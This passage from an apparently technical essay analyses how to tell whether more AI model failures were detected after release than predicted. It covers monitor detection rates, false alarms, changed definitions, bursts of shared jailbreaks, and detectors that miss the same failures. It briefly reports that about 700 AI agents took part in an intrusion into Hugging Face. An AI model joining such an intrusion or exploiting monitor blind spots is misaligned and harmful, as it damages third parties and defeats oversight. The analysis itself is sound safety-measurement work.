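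The number of detected failures therefore sets a minimum for the true number of failures, but no maximum. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that, without further assumptions, the counts are always consistent with full reporting. If all 8 detections are genuine, at least 8 failures occurred, or at least 0.8 per million conversations.

The break-even detection rate is the one at which the estimate would predict exactly the count that monitoring produced:

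d* = K/(Nλ0) = 8/(10 × 1) = 0.8

If the break-even detection rate d* is above 1, no possible detection rate can raise the expected count to the detected count. The detected count stops being surprising well below d*, since the prior already gives 8 or more detections a 5% probability at a detection rate of 0.27. To defend the estimate this way, the developer has to argue that monitoring catches more than a quarter of failures rather than a tenth.

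### When a count of zero means nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a monitor whose counts of zero failures were almost uninformative. The monitor was an automated gate that checked generated test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

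The gate rejected a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A language model also judged each conversation, but the gate did not use its scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 125. The study is small and comes from a single company, and detecting 0 of 23 is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 13%. But the gate's design explains the result better than chance does, because the gate would have reported zero defects that broke no fixed rule, however often the agent made them.

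Delayed reporting can also produce a low count. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) treats delay and under-reporting as separate problems that can occur together. If reviewers have confirmed only 40% of the detections they will eventually confirm, a detection rate of 0.1 is effectively 0.04 for now, and the chance of counting zero failures rises from 44% to 69%.

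### False detections

So far every detection has been a real failure. Suppose that monitoring also flags f innocent conversations per million. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of cases that an imperfect judge flags. For rare failures it reduces to

flagged rate ≈ dλ + f

False detections matter most for rare failures, because the first term shrinks as failures become rarer, while the second, which comes from the millions of conversations without a failure, does not. If f is 0.2 per million, or one false alarm in 5 million conversations, the developer should expect 2 false detections over 10 million conversations, but only 1 true detection if the estimate is right.

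To get the new predictive distribution, add a Poisson count with mean 2 to the negative binomial count from before.

| Detected count or more | Probability with no false detections | Probability with 0.2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

The 5% threshold rises from 4 detections to 7, and the 1% threshold from 6 to 9. Eight detections are still surprising at the 5% level but no longer at the 1% level.

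An antibody survey from the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much a small false-positive rate can matter. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for who had volunteered, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. But the test had given 2 positives among 401 samples known to have no antibodies. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw results, allowing for uncertainty about the test's errors, and got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate, which means all 50 positives could have been false.

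The corrected rate is the flagged rate minus f, divided by d. With 8 detections in 10 million conversations, f at 0.2 per million and d at 0.1, it is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.1, or 6 per million. If f were 0.7 per million, the corrected rate would be 1 per million and the conflict would disappear. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With d at 0.1, the correction multiplies any error in f by ten. Reusing error rates measured on an older model also assumes that the judge behaves the same way on the new model.

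It is hard to show in advance that f is below 0.2 per million, because the developer would need to run the detector on about 15 million conversations known to be free of failures and get no flags. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* avoids the need for known negatives by treating every positive as false, which gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate. In the running example, the same assumption gives an upper limit of 0.8 per million for f, enough to account for the whole count.

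Reading the 8 flagged conversations is much easier. Human review should settle most cases of nerve-agent instructions but fewer cases of, say, emotional reliance on a chatbot. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether mental health responses were acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Exposure and definition

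Underestimated use could also explain the surplus, but at a detection rate of 0.1, it would take 80 million conversations to expect 8 detections. Developers log their traffic, so they are unlikely to miss 70 million conversations. They are more likely to measure exposure in the wrong unit. If each reply carries its own risk and conversations become twice as long, the expected number of failures doubles while the number of conversations stays the same. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates measure user distress, not model failures, but they show how much a rate can depend on its unit.

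Williams and colleagues say that traffic can also differ from the sample behind a forecast for reasons such as new applications, world events, third-party tools and seasonal habits. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and say that good results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

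Suppose that a tenth of conversations now use a tool that didn't exist during testing, and that the failure rate elsewhere is still 1 per million. To bring the overall rate to 8 per million, conversations with the tool would have to fail 71 times per million, and about 7 of the 8 detections should involve it. If the tool made no difference, the chance that 7 or more of the 8 would involve it is below 1 in a million.

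Even so, a pattern like that could mean either that the tool causes failures or that it produces logs in which the monitor finds failures more easily. Stoner and colleagues show that their model cannot automatically determine whether a factor affects the true rate or the reporting of it.

A developer can also create a surplus by broadening the failure category after release. Suppose the estimate covered complete instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer later began counting partial ones. If 6 of the 8 detections meet only the new definition, only 2 can be compared with the estimate, and the probability of 2 or more under the prior is 26%. OpenAI cautions that its figures may change materially as it refines its definitions, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on rates this low. The developer can avoid this problem by continuing to use the old definition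 to check the estimate, as Williams and colleagues did by freezing their grader prompts.

These explanations have different consequences for the release. If the extra detections come from false alarms or better monitoring, the current failure rate is lower than it looked. If they come from new users or a new tool, the failure rate really is higher now, though the estimate may have been right for the traffic it described. If they come from a broader definition, the partial instructions may still be harmful enough to count against the release, even though nobody had forecast them.

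### One cause, many counted failures

The Poisson model does not hold when failures are connected. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could therefore count the intrusion as 1 failure or as 700.

Suppose that failures come only in bursts of 80, perhaps because users share each successful jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Monitoring would catch about 8 failures from each burst. If the overall rate is still 1 per million, 10 million conversations contain an average of 10 failures, or one eighth of a burst. Most periods of that length would have no failures, and a few would have 80.

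Under gamma(2, 2), the chance of 8 or more detections is then about 7%, compared with 0.1% when failures are independent. The developer could instead count bursts. At a detection rate of 0.1, monitoring would almost certainly catch at least one failure in any burst of 80, so the detection rate for bursts is close to 1. Under the prior, the probability of one or more bursts is 11%.

The posterior changes even more. The probability that the rate exceeds the release limit is 59% given eight independent detections but about 5% given a single burst, because a burst counts as only one observation, however many conversations it affects. The 80 failures still caused harm, so a developer worried about bursts may want a separate limit on their size.

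The estimate and the count have to use the same unit. If a developer merges 8 detections into one incident but still expects 1 detection, the two will seem to match exactly, when the developer should expect one eighth of an incident. Real bursts vary in size, and a developer who doesn't know the sizes in advance can replace the Poisson model with one that allows extra variation. Stoner and colleagues suggest a negative binomial distribution for the true count, and show that the detected count is then negative binomial too.

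A shared cause isn't enough to justify merging failures. If a model fails in one dialect and 8 unconnected users of that dialect run into the problem, the 8 failures are still independent events. They will continue at the same rate until someone fixes the model, and merging them would hide that rate.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about the 8 detections or the monitoring.

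| Explanation | What the developer should find | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate was too low | Genuine, unconnected failures, and monitoring that catches about 10% | Rule out the other rows, then collect more data |
| Monitoring is better than assumed | It catches well over a quarter of known failures | Planted failures or a second detector |
| False detections | Most of the 8 turn out to be harmless | Human review of every detection |
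| Underestimated use | More conversations, or longer ones, than planned | Traffic logs |
| New users or tools | Most of the 8 come from the new traffic | Detection rates and counts for each kind of traffic |
| A broader definition | Some of the 8 fall outside the original category | Regrading under the old definition |
| A burst | The 8 share a date, a prompt or a source | Conversation logs |

Reading the 8 conversations tests several rows at once, so it should come first. Measuring the detection rate takes more work.

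Ten known failures planted in the logs are too few to estimate the detection rate d precisely. If monitoring catches 1 of 10, the best estimate of d is 0.1, but a rate of 0.27 would produce a result that low about 20% of the time. If it catches 10 of 100, the 95% interval for d runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, the probability of 8 or more detections under the prior is only a little over 1%, so better detection would no longer be a good explanation for the count.

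Failures planted to measure a detector's detection rate have to resemble real ones. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied was better at detecting faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that depended on several turns, such as losing track of a shopping cart. A test made up of obvious failures would overstate the detection rate and make the conflict look smaller than it is.

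An audit of randomly chosen conversations avoids that bias, because the failures in it are real. It works well for common defects, like those in the ordering agent, but poorly for rare ones. Even if the true rate is 8 per million, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding a single missed failure. Williams and colleagues suggest reducing this burden in simulated releases by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. The same approach would work for an audit.

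A second detector that works independently of the first can be used to estimate the first one's detection rate, d, which is roughly the share of the second detector's catches that the first also caught. Suppose the second detector catches half of all failures. If the estimate was right and the first detector caught 8 of 10 failures, the second should catch about 5, including about 4 that the first also caught, which gives a d of 0.8. If there were really 80 failures, the second should catch about 40, of which the first caught only about 4, which gives a d of 0.1.

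Medical researchers use a similar method when no test is perfect. *Improving the accuracy of Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) incidence estimates* infers the error rates of several tests from how often they agree. The basic method assumes the tests err independently, so the paper adds a term for errors that tend to occur together in the same patient.

Detectors that miss the same failures could badly mislead an AI developer. Suppose there were 80 failures, 10 of them blatant, and each of two detectors catches 80% of the blatant ones and none of the rest. Each then catches 8 failures, with about 6 in common. From this overlap, the developer would estimate a detection rate of about 0.8 and a total of about 10 failures. That total closely matches the pre-release estimate of 1 per million, but the true rate is 8 per million because both detectors missed the 70 failures that weren't blatant.
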